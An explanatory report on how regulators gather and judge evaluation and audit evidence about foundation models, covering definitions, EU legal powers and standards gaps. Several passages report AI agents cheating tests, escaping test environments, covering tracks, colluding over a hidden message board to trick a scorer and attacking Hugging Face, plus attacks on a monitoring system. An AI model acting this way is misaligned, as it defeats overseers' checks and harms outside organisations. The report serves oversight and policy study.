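# How regulators obtain and assess evidence from evaluations and audits of foundation models

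## What evaluation and audit evidence is, and why regulators depend on developers for it

A foundation model is an AI model trained on very broad data, which lets it do many different tasks, from writing text and computer code to interpreting images. In EU law, the term is "general-purpose AI model", and the developer, meaning the company that trains the model, is the "provider". OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are well-known families. Other companies build applications on these models, so a fault in one model can affect hundreds of products. Regulators want to know what the models can do, how they fail and whether developers have the risks under control. Developers hold most of this evidence, and the methods for producing and checking it are new.

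A chatbot includes other components besides its model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a British study of how companies and governments test foundation models, describes what users normally reach as a "filtered" model. One component blocks prompts that look dangerous, another stops unsafe answers before the user sees them, and tools such as a search engine or a calculator add abilities that the model lacks on its own. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the underlying model may still contain that information. For this reason, developers often give US government testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, as Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. When testing a finished product, evaluators should instead access it the way its users do, according to Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators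 test AI systems as opposed to models*. Customers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on specialised data, which may undo its safety features. A test result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was tested.

### The main kinds of evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule that lets anyone compare models. GPQA-Diamond, for example, consists of difficult science questions. NIST, the US government's standards institute, used the results of 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond and two other benchmarks to show how evaluators can state the uncertainty around a score. Benchmarks are fairly cheap and easy to repeat. Their best-known weakness is contamination. If the questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability.

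In red teaming, people attack a system to find its flaws. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions an attack in which someone splits a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and sends them from several accounts. Academics demonstrated this method before anyone discovered it in real use. Outside testers often overlook it because they test a single product's defences, not the developer's controls across accounts. A red team can prove that a system has a flaw by breaking in, but if it fails, it has shown only that its members found no way through with the time and skill they had.

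Studies with human users measure whether people do a task better with a model than with the tools they already have, such as internet search. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites a 2024 study by RAND, an American research organisation, on whether using a model to plan a biological attack adds to the risk, compared with using the internet alone. Such a study measures something closer to the harm that worries regulators than a biology quiz does, although planning an attack in a study is still very different from carrying one out.

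Developers keep internal logs and records mostly for their own use. These include transcripts of tests, records of the computing power that each training run used, incident reports, and messages in which staff approved a release or objected to it. Their value is clearest when a score is misleading. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written by the AI institutes of nine countries and the European Union through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists ways a model can score well without solving the task. It may look up the answers online, switch off the checks that its code fails, or find a solution file left in the test environment. The average score doesn't show whether any of this happened, so someone has to read the transcript.

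An audit can draw on all of this material. In an early example, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The review covered a developer's assessment of its own risks, whereas most outside work looks only at what a model can do.

### Evaluation, verification, assessment and audit

Brundage and colleagues offer the clearest definitions. **Evaluation** is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models or systems, or of the organisations that run them. **Verification**, which is narrower, confirms whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. **Assessment** is any work that involves evaluation, verification or both. An **audit** is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that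 stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets applicable standards.

Suppose a developer states that its model gives amateurs no useful help in building a biological weapon. A scientist who measures how much help the model gives is evaluating it. An inspector who checks the logs to confirm that the developer ran the test it describes, on the version it released, is verifying a claim. Both activities are assessments. An auditor might do both, examine how the company decided to release the model, and then report whether the statement holds or whether the company followed its own safety policy. In the second case, the policy is the audit criterion, which is the standard against which the auditor compares the findings.

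Definitions of evaluation and audit vary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks presented to a model, which excludes the organisation behind the model. Among the experts whom the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed, two described evaluations as a part of auditing, and two others described audits as a kind of evaluation. More of them agreed that audits are broader and also cover development processes and governance. So when a developer announces that outsiders have "audited" its model, a regulator still has to ask what they did.

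A regulator also has to ask who carried out an assessment. In a first-party assessment, the developer examines itself. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, said of this practice at a workshop covered by Princeton CITP that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". A second-party assessor is an outsider contracted by the developer and dependent on it. A third party is independent. The developer's own staff know the most but have the strongest motive to be lenient, while independent assessors tend to have credibility but not much access. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, sees outside assessments as a way to confirm a company's claims, test them by independent methods and bring in expertise the company lacks.

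People often use "third-party" to mean any outsider. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like that of employees. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) presents this as the field's first embedded third-party partnership. But another part of Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to companies, so under the definitions above Accenture looks more like a second party.

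### What the developer holds and what it chooses to show

The developer has the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. It also has the training data, the logs, the results of its own tests and the staff who can explain them. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the start of 2026, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and that evaluators rarely if ever received training data or even basic documents on how a developer had trained its model. Evaluators also could not always be sure that they were testing the same model throughout, because developers sometimes update a model during an evaluation, or swap in a weaker version when their servers are overloaded, without telling them.

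Developers also decide which results to publish. They usually release a new model with a "system card", a document describing the model's properties and risks. Some cards mention outside testers without naming them, and many don't explain how the testers worked. The contracts for these tests are mostly confidential, so regulators rarely see what the parties agreed about scope or publication. A system card can mislead even when every result on it is true, if the developer ran other tests and left out the bad results.

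Some secrecy is justified. A detailed account of how a model might help with a chemical weapon could help someone build one, and developers have trade secrets to protect. Brundage and colleagues accept this but think these reasons explain only part of what is missing from public reports.

Developers also control how much time evaluators get. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release. SecureBio got four, and narrowed its work. According to the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators are so rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

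Government bodies are in a stronger position, though in the United States they too have relied on consent. By May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, under agreements with developers. Edwards reports new agreements that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. (The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, the name used in Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) In September the heads of the main American developers met President Trump and signed a voluntary pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator. Binding rules are beginning to appear at state level, and three states have taken early steps towards third-party audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's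 *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The EU has gone further and given its AI Office a legal mandate to evaluate general-purpose models.

A regulator with a legal right to a developer's documents may still lack staff who can interpret them. Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the whole field of evaluation consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Governments find it hard to recruit and keep specialists, and many of those they find have worked for the developers or alongside their staff. A regulator may therefore depend on a developer both for the evidence and for help in understanding it.

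### What "no settled standards" means

The European Union has a settled system for radio equipment. The manufacturer tests its product against a published standard, keeps the technical file and takes legal responsibility for declaring that the product complies. For riskier products, an accredited outside body must review the design and run tests. A regulator reading the file knows what its terms mean, which tests to expect, what result counts as a pass and whether the tester was competent.

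None of this is fixed for foundation models. The vocabulary varies, as the definitions of "evaluation" above show, and so do the methods. Two competent evaluators may make different assumptions about attackers, word their prompts differently and score the answers by different rules, which makes their results hard to compare. There is no common pass mark. Organisations differ over what counts as a dangerous capability and how much risk is acceptable, and they often don't write down their criteria. Brundage and colleagues were still proposing an accreditation scheme for assessors in January 2026, and in September Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard existed for a rigorous audit. This lack of standards weakens even honest verification, because a developer can claim only that it thought about safety before release, and the public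 would learn almost nothing from an auditor confirming that.

GovAI's *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy* reported to the US government that there were too few experts, too little access and no established criteria or methods. The Ada Lovelace Institute later examined the problem more closely. Between January and April 2024, its researchers interviewed 16 experts from developers, evaluation companies, academic labs and civil society, and reviewed the published literature. They concluded that evaluations alone cannot establish that a foundation model, or a product built on it, is safe for people and society in real conditions. A system may behave differently in use than in a test, and much depends on who uses it and for what. AI evaluators also lack the well-developed theory that aerospace engineers and drug makers use to judge how far a test result generalises. The institute wanted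 evaluations to be used alongside codes of practice, incident reporting and monitoring after release. It considered them useful to regulators for exploring risks and investigating particular developers, but less ready to serve as a condition for putting a model on the market.

Sixteen interviews cannot show how common a problem is, and the models of early 2024 are long out of date, but the main finding has held up. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR in September 2026 that it remains very difficult to make sure that results are informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, thinks that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex. Evidence can still support a limited conclusion without showing that a model is safe in general. Mallen, for example, sees fairly strong evidence that current models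 do not game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

Formal standards work has picked up since 2024, mostly on the parts that are easiest to standardise. In January 2026 CAISI published a draft guide to automated benchmarks. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, calls the guide voluntary and says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its guide for outside evaluators, which UK AISI, the British government's institute for testing AI, describes as the network's first. It gives practical advice, such as tuning prompts on one set of questions and reporting results on another. But it covers only existing automated tests, not red teaming, tests of AI agents or studies with human users. It also leaves out how to interpret results,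 which is the guidance a regulator most needs.

NIST's more general work includes an outline for an international standard on AI testing, which avoids prescribing methods because NIST considers them too much in flux. A newer NIST draft, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), sets out a four-stage procedure for organisations to design their own assessments.

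The harmonised standards now in preparation under the EU's AI Act cover high-risk AI systems, a separate legal category from general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law unless the authorities prove otherwise. General-purpose models have a voluntary Code of Practice, which does not carry that presumption. Under the Code, model evaluations should be valid and reproducible, but these criteria apply to the test and do not set a score that the model must reach.

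Even the high-risk standards have run late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small expert group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. One standard, on quality management, which concerns how a company organises its work, passed on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). Galisai (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to AI itself, because the same system can behave differently from one run to the next, its behaviour depends on its data, it changes over its lifetime, and evaluation practice is immature.

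Evaluators and developers have meanwhile started working on their own rules. Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, the voluntary standard behind SecureBio's disclosure. The standard sets minimum conditions for their work and includes questions about conflicts of interest. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers.

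## Deciding whether to explore, investigate or audit

Before a regulator asks a developer for evidence, it has to decide what it wants to find out. It may want to learn what a new model can do, to test a suspicion about a particular model, or to establish whether a developer meets a rule. Evidence gathered for one of these purposes may be nearly useless for another. For example, a list of odd behaviours from a week of open-ended testing doesn't show that a company broke a rule. A developer can also pass an audit even though its model has hazards that the rule doesn't cover.

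In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute ranked exploration as the most workable regulatory use of evaluations, ahead of investigating a particular model or organisation. Using evaluations as a condition of market entry, where a developer may not release or sell a model until it passes, ranked last. The ranking makes sense because a test that is unreliable, or has little connection with real-world harm, matters much more when its result can keep a product off the market than when the result is one piece of information among several.

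### Three uses of an evaluation

A regulator explores when it has no specific concern but wants to understand a new system. In its first year, UK AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the most capable ones available, because it expected to learn most from them. Exploration produces a list of capabilities and behaviours that deserve attention, including some far from the system's intended use. The Ada Lovelace Institute did not expect exploration to trigger action directly. The list can help a regulator decide where to send its staff, what research to fund and which rules to start drafting. The evidence can be fairly weak, and even a single transcript may justify a closer look, because a regulator that follows up a fluke loses only some time.

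An investigation starts from a suspicion, perhaps after an incident, a complaint or a strange result in earlier testing, and the evaluator designs a test to confirm or refute it. The institute's interviewees found this approach more promising in the short term than general safety requirements. They did not think the results would meet the standard for legal evidence, but a bad result could justify examining the company's internal data and processes, and could help a small regulator choose which cases to pursue. The evidence therefore has to be strong enough to justify the next step, and a request for documents requires weaker evidence than a fine. A test that finds nothing weakens the suspicion only if it would probably have detected the behaviour had it been present.

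The EU's AI Office has already made both investigative and audit-like requests for information. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) broke into outside organisations' systems in separate incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office judged the documents that the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient and sent them requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. These requests were investigative because specific incidents had triggered them. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes another set of requests, to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. These were closer to an audit, because the AI Office could compare each company's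 conduct with a requirement and needed no theory about what had gone wrong.

When regulators use evaluations to control market entry, the process starts when a developer wants to release a model and ends in a pass or a fail. The regulator can then allow, delay or refuse the release. This use needs the strongest evidence because a wrong result could expose the public to a dangerous product or keep out a safe one. The Ada Lovelace Institute had argued in an earlier report for an approval process like the one the US Food and Drug Administration runs for high-risk drugs and devices. Even under that process, evaluations would be only part of the evidence, alongside internal and third-party audits.

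The car industry, aviation and medicine reached this point by revising their tests over time and collecting evidence on how test results relate to real injuries. Crash tests correspond fairly directly to real crashes. It is harder to set a threshold for harm to mental health or to society, although drug trials do measure some mental effects. Better science would not entirely settle where to set thresholds, because how much risk people should accept in return for a useful product is a political question.

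The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code, requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also add a safety margin to allow for problems such as tests that underestimate the model. They may go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable. Release therefore depends on evaluations, but the developer sets the criterion and judges whether its own model meets it.

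Exploration ranks first partly because it requires the least, which could make a regulator too comfortable with it. Some of the institute's interviewees thought that even the best evaluations were "pointless" if nobody acted on them. One said that many companies test without first deciding which results would be acceptable, so everything depends on how executives interpret the results afterwards. A regulator that only explores can also end up with results but no prior decision about which ones would be acceptable.

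### How exploration leads to an audit criterion

Brundage and colleagues say an audit criterion can come from the company's own claims and policies, the applicable regulations or the industry's best practice. An audit cannot cover a hazard that none of these addresses, a point that opponents of compulsory audits have stressed. *Required Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and internet policy agency, quotes a commenter who opposed required audits of AI in employment because "mature, auditable, and accepted standards" for bias did not exist. NTIA acknowledged the objection but still favoured required independent evaluations where the risk warrants them, as a check on false claims. The objection has some merit, but it is a reason to explore first, because waiting will not produce the missing standard.

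An example of exploration is the study METR published in May 2026 of the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which also supplied non-public information. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the job or to appear to have finished it. METR gave little weight to benchmarks that try to measure a model's tendencies. It considered other evidence, including the incentives that training created and the companies' own red teaming. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the study documented 44 incidents, including escapes from test environments and attempts to cover tracks. The study gave regulators a hazard they could describe, that an agent may break the rules of a task to complete it, and a condition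 that seems to bring it on, that the task is hard.

A regulator could then have written a criterion, though none did. For example, it could have required developers to detect within one hour any agent that reaches the open internet from a closed test. A rule that "developers must keep their agents under control" would sound stronger, but two auditors could examine the same company and reach opposite conclusions about whether it complied.

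An audit would come next. The auditor would inspect the network settings, sample the logs, stage an escape and time the alarm, then report whether the developer had met the one-hour limit over a stated period. Such an audit is worthwhile because it can reveal when a company has fallen far short of even a simple rule. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI took at least a week from the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible.

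The same events also show what such a rule would have missed. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee working under contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in its own test environment, used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a test of hacking skill. Some gave up their own attempts so that others could learn from the result. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this, and around 700 agents joined it. Earlier accounts had mentioned one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). In their written reasoning, the agents most often said they wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick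 it.

A checklist for the hacking test might have covered whether an agent solved its task, cheated or got out, but it would probably not have included cooperation among hundreds of agents that were supposed to be working separately. An alarm for agents reaching the internet would not have gone off when they used the message board, because the board ran on a service inside OpenAI's network. The investigators learned how the agents cooperated by analysing about 1,300 transcripts and following up what they found.

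The inquiry was only partly exploratory. A known incident prompted it, and OpenAI had already disclosed the message board at a security conference. METR had also published a list of questions for such investigations in late July, including whether different copies of a model had colluded, but that question did not describe how collusion worked. After a serious incident, a regulator probably wants an inquiry with a specific trigger and an open-ended method.

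With these findings, our imaginary regulator could revise its criterion to cover communication between agents in separate tests, but someone would then have to look for gaps in the new version. METR (2026) reported a similar exercise in October, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A monitoring system can have such weaknesses even if it meets every written requirement.

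The EU Code of Practice contains parts of this cycle. Signatories must take serious incidents and near misses into account when they list a model's risks, and must consider information about similar models as well as their own. An incident at one company can therefore change what another company has to look for. The Code also divides a signatory's assessment of its safety framework into "adherence" (whether the company followed the framework) and "adequacy" (whether the framework suits the risks). An auditor can judge adherence by comparing the company's conduct with the framework, but adequacy is harder to judge because the framework leaves out anything its writers failed to think of.

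### Fixed criteria and training to the test

With fixed criteria, every developer faces the same demand and can prepare for it, and a court can check whether the regulator applied the criteria correctly. Open-ended inquiries can be unfair when one developer is examined more closely than others. METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's agents closely, but nobody has published an equally close study of a rival's agents over a comparable week. The findings are therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI is worse than other developers, and METR's earlier study found similar misconduct across the industry.

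A developer that knows the questions in a fixed test can train its model on them, or on close imitations, and raise the score without reducing the hazard. The Ada Lovelace Institute points to Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that it had put software for cheating emissions tests into 11 million vehicles. Yarin Gal, then research director at UK AISI, advised evaluators to "[a]lways assume your evaluation setting is adversarial." Developers can also train for a test without intending fraud, since engineers who work to improve a well-known safety score may sincerely believe that they are making the model safer.

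By 2026 the model could also try to game a test. Some of OpenAI's agents had read the published paper about the hacking test and wrongly concluded that the scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, so they put a lot of effort into making their cheating look legitimate. Publishing the details of a test helps outside scientists check it, but can also help the model taking it.

One answer is to keep the test secret. UK AISI withholds details of its methods for this reason. But the public can't judge whether a secret test is any good, and a developer that fails may struggle to contest the result. The regulator also needs staff who can write new questions, or money to commission them. The test becomes less secret with use, because an evaluator who sends questions to a model on the developer's servers may be showing them to the developer. The Code of Practice addresses part of this problem by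 having signatories promise not to train on the inputs or outputs of independent external evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' permission.

A sensible compromise is for the regulator to publish the dangerous capability it is testing for and the level that counts as a failure, but keep the tasks confidential and replace them regularly. A developer could still train on similar tasks, but the model would have to handle questions it hasn't seen, which is closer to what the regulator cares about.

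### The limits of open-ended testing

Open-ended work finds more, but it's expensive and hard to repeat. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but had to return twice for more data and experiments. Readers discussing the full report on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, noted that the analysis used roughly $400,000 of computing at OpenAI's expense, and that the investigators could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. The investigators also relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, mostly on a model that had played a small part in the incident. In one case the AI's account of a malicious act didn't make clear how deceptive the act was, and the investigators had to correct it.

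None of this makes the main findings doubtful. The transcripts exist, and counting the agents on a message board doesn't depend much on anyone's judgement. The finer claims, such as what usually motivated the agents, depend more on how the investigators chose and read their examples, and a company facing a fine would attack those claims. If a regulator wants to act on an exploratory finding, it should first turn the finding into a narrow test that another team can run. It can also follow a suggestion from one of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees, that evaluators declare their plans publicly in advance to make bad results harder to hide. An exploratory investigator can't list the findings beforehand but can commit to the hours, the access and the rules for reporting.

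The agreed scope can also limit an open-ended investigation. OpenAI defined the period under review as 7 to 13 July, although its agents had been using such message boards in training since May and the compromise of its own systems continued after the 13th. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. METR took no payment, and Greenblatt called the access an excellent precedent. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network compared the arrangement to an aircraft manufacturer limiting a crash investigation. The comparison seems fair. The investigators worked carefully within the limits, but those limits excluded why the behaviour arose, which a regulator would need to know to write a good rule.

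### Combining the two

Three years before these events, GovAI, a research non-profit based in Oxford, proposed a way to use both approaches. *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (Thornton, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) recommended that auditors use benchmarks wherever clear ones exist. Where there are no clear benchmarks, auditors should try to bring out the harmful behaviour. METR's predecessor did this with GPT-4 and Claude before their release, testing how far the models could copy themselves and acquire resources. A failed attempt is some evidence that the behaviour is absent, but not a guarantee. Where auditors don't know what to look for, the proposal recommends exploratory research, such as studies of a model's internal workings.

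This scheme has the advantage of matching the method to how well people understand each hazard. An audit could use a benchmark for one hazard and free exploration for another, and auditors could move from exploration towards benchmarks as knowledge of a hazard improves. Its weakness is the auditor's incentives. Benchmarks are cheap and produce tidy numbers, while exploration takes skilled people and may produce nothing, so an auditor on a fixed fee will be tempted to run a lot of benchmarks. Thornton and colleagues worried about "box-ticking exercises" and suggested that several independent auditors examine the same company and compare their findings. France already requires two firms to audit the accounts of listed companies jointly and to report where they disagree.

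Brundage and colleagues take a similar view. They want a standardised process, but they would let auditors define their own metrics and change the scope as issues emerge. But a company can hardly comply with a criterion that its auditor invents halfway through the audit. The best solution is for the auditor to give an opinion on conformity using only criteria that the company knew in advance, and to report anything else it finds as observations, without a pass or fail. The regulator could then investigate the observations or use them to write next year's criteria.

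The law allows for some exploration, mostly in Europe. Signatories of the Code of Practice must include open-ended testing in their evaluations to find unexpected behaviours. METR's sample *Safety Security Framework* (2025) shows how a developer might combine fixed risk tiers and set points for testing with a search for surprises. But under the Code, the developer does the exploring. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act when a developer's answers fall short, but this power is more useful for following up a concern than for general exploration.

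In the United States the question is still open because the state audit laws are too new to show how auditors will read their scope. A law that has auditors check only whether a company followed its own policy would leave them little room to look beyond that policy, unless they may also report what it omits. In *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, Whitford (2026) points out that lawmakers have yet to work out how to deal with events like the summer's incidents, which were serious but happened in testing and training and did not threaten imminent catastrophe. Audit criteria written only for catastrophes would have given an auditor no reason to examine the message board.

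### Signs of a wrong choice

The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests asking, for any evaluation, what its target is, who its audience is, and what a given result would mean and lead to. The last question is the most useful for catching mistakes. A regulator that cannot say before the test what it would do with a bad result is exploring, even if it commissioned the work as an investigation or audit.

Readers can usually tell from the conclusion that an audit had no real criterion. The report calls the company's safety processes "appropriate" or "robust", and readers can't think of a fact that would have changed the verdict. A regulator that receives such a report should ask the auditor what would have counted as a failure. If the auditor has no answer, the report gives no assurance, though it may still contain useful observations.

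The opposite mistake is to treat an exploratory result as a pass. A developer might announce that outside experts spent two weeks with its model and found nothing alarming. As with a failed red-team attack, this shows only that these experts found nothing in the time they had. A regulator could learn more from the result if the experts had said beforehand which problems they were looking for and had shown that their methods could find those problems in a model known to have them.

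A regulator can be slow to notice that it has chosen the wrong approach. If scores on a required test keep rising while incidents become more common, developers have probably tailored their models to the test, or the hazard has moved to something the test doesn't measure, and the regulator should go back to exploring. But if several rounds of open-ended testing have found the same behaviour and nobody has begun to draft a criterion for it, more exploration mainly delays the decision about what developers must do.

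## Using legal powers to obtain documents and access

The European Union can now demand documents and access to models from developers, and can fine those that refuse. California and New York require developers to report certain things to the state, but neither state's law gives it a right to test a model. The US federal government and the United Kingdom test models when developers agree.

Before August 2026, EU officials depended on offers of access, such as Anthropic's offer to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, use the Mythos model. In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, as saying that information requests and, where necessary, model access would become mandatory that month.

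### The EU procedure

The procedure has up to three steps: a structured dialogue, a request for information and an evaluation of the model. The AI Office can skip the dialogue, and in some cases it can evaluate the model without asking for documents first.

In a structured dialogue, the AI Office asks a developer about its internal tests, safeguards and other ways of reducing risk. This helps officials learn which documents exist before they write a formal demand. The Commission cannot fine a developer merely for being unhelpful at this stage. Similar informal contacts took place in July 2026. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their hacking incidents before making them public, and that officials were already considering a more formal follow-up.

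A request for information is the first step with legal force. The European Commission can ask for the documents that developers must keep under the AI Act, including technical documentation and, for the most powerful models, records of evaluations and risk assessments. It can also ask for anything else it needs to assess compliance, according to its *Article 91* page. That could include test transcripts, security logs or the messages in which staff discussed a release. But the Commission must tie each request to a duty in the Act, so the power suits an audit or an investigation better than open-ended exploration. The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can partly get round this limit by asking the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own tasks.

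The Commission's request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. A vague question lets a developer answer narrowly and makes it hard for the Commission to prove that the answer is incomplete. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for any errors.

The third step is for the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds:

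- to assess whether the developer complies with the Act, where the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient;
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the Scientific Panel.

The compliance ground applies to any general-purpose model, but the AI Office must request documents first. The systemic-risk ground requires no earlier request, but it applies only to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, mostly those trained with very large amounts of computing power. If the panel warned that such a model, newly released, could help an amateur build a biological weapon, the AI Office could seek access to the model without requesting documents first.

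The Act doesn't define "insufficient". A missing answer would clearly qualify, but a full answer that the AI Office doubts is a harder case. A developer might argue that officials should ask again before testing anything. The AI Office could reasonably reply that a document describing a test can rarely show that someone else would get the same result.

A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, this applies to a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores a request, supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or fails to give access for an evaluation. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with €20 billion, the ceiling is €600 million. (The 7% that appears in some press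 reports is for other breaches of the Act.)

The maximum fine for withholding evidence is the same as for breaking the underlying rule. A developer that expects the evidence to reveal a serious breach might therefore think it has little to lose by withholding it. The Commission could presumably fine the developer for both, but it has not yet fined anyone under these rules, so nobody knows how it would treat such a case.

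Articles 91 and 92 don't allow officials to search a developer's offices or question its staff. But according to Mondaq, Article 75a provides for inspections and interviews when an AI system, as opposed to a model, falls under the AI Office's exclusive competence. The office oversees systems that a company builds on its own model, and ChatGPT seems to be one. Inspecting such a system might produce evidence about the underlying model, as long as the system was the real subject of the inspection.

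### What the Commission can ask for when it tests a model

Article 92 mentions access through APIs, which let software send questions to a model and receive its answers, and through other "appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) makes it much harder for a developer to read this narrowly and offer roughly what a paying customer gets. Its rules on access are in Article 2, and it entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

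The Commission must first adopt a decision specifying the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, including the time limit. It may add minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before the model replies) and throughput (how many requests the model handles in a given time). Testing an agent may involve thousands of long runs, so a developer could formally grant access but prevent the evaluation by allowing only ten requests a minute. Performance requirements could also help prevent developers from swapping in a weaker version of the model when their servers are busy.

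Article 2 then lists the kinds of access that the Commission may request:

- **APIs and "internal access".** The regulation doesn't define the second term, but it presumably means the tools that a developer's own teams use.
- **Source code.** Evaluators could see how the software around the model works, including how it filters requests.
- **Model weights.** With the weights, evaluators can study the model's internal workings, or train it further to find out what it can do without its safety training.
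- **Hosting infrastructure.** Access to the computers that run the model could help evaluators check that they are testing the version that customers use, with the same safeguards around it.
- **The system's state during an interaction.** Evaluators may inspect and change it while the model is working. They could, for example, pause an agent in the middle of a task, remove a clue that it is in a test, and see whether it behaves differently.

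The access may also include, but is not limited to, every level that the developer gives its employees. This is perhaps the most useful provision in the article, because the Commission doesn't need to know in advance what tools a company has built, and the company can hardly claim that a form of access is technically impossible if its engineers use it every day.

Access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, so the Commission is not entitled to all of this in every case. If officials wanted to know only whether a chatbot refuses certain questions, they would have trouble justifying a demand for the weights. Article 2 also does not settle whether access to the weights means receiving a copy or working on the developer's machines. The weights are among a developer's most valuable assets, and a copy held in Brussels would be another target for thieves, so the conditions in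 the decision are likely to matter a lot to both sides. The list does not mention training data, but it is open-ended, and the Commission can ask about the data under Article 91.

Developers must also make sure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede an appropriate evaluation. An evaluator subject to the same filters, request limits and account suspensions as ordinary users might learn almost nothing about the model itself. The word "other" suggests that the requirement also covers contract terms, such as a clause forbidding certain tests. A developer can still argue that a given restriction is too minor to materially impede the evaluation.

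The Commission may also require the developer to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The developer could use such logs to work out what the Commission suspects and train the model for its questions. But logs also help a developer notice intruders and check a result that it disputes. If the Commission has them switched off, it will need to keep careful records of its own, or it may be unable to defend its findings.

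The developer must provide access without undue delay and within the time limit. The Commission can run the tests with its own staff or appoint independent experts to do so.

The Commission's consultation draft had the same two parts as the final regulation. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes them as arrangements for evaluations, including the selection of experts, and safeguards for proceedings that may lead to a fine.

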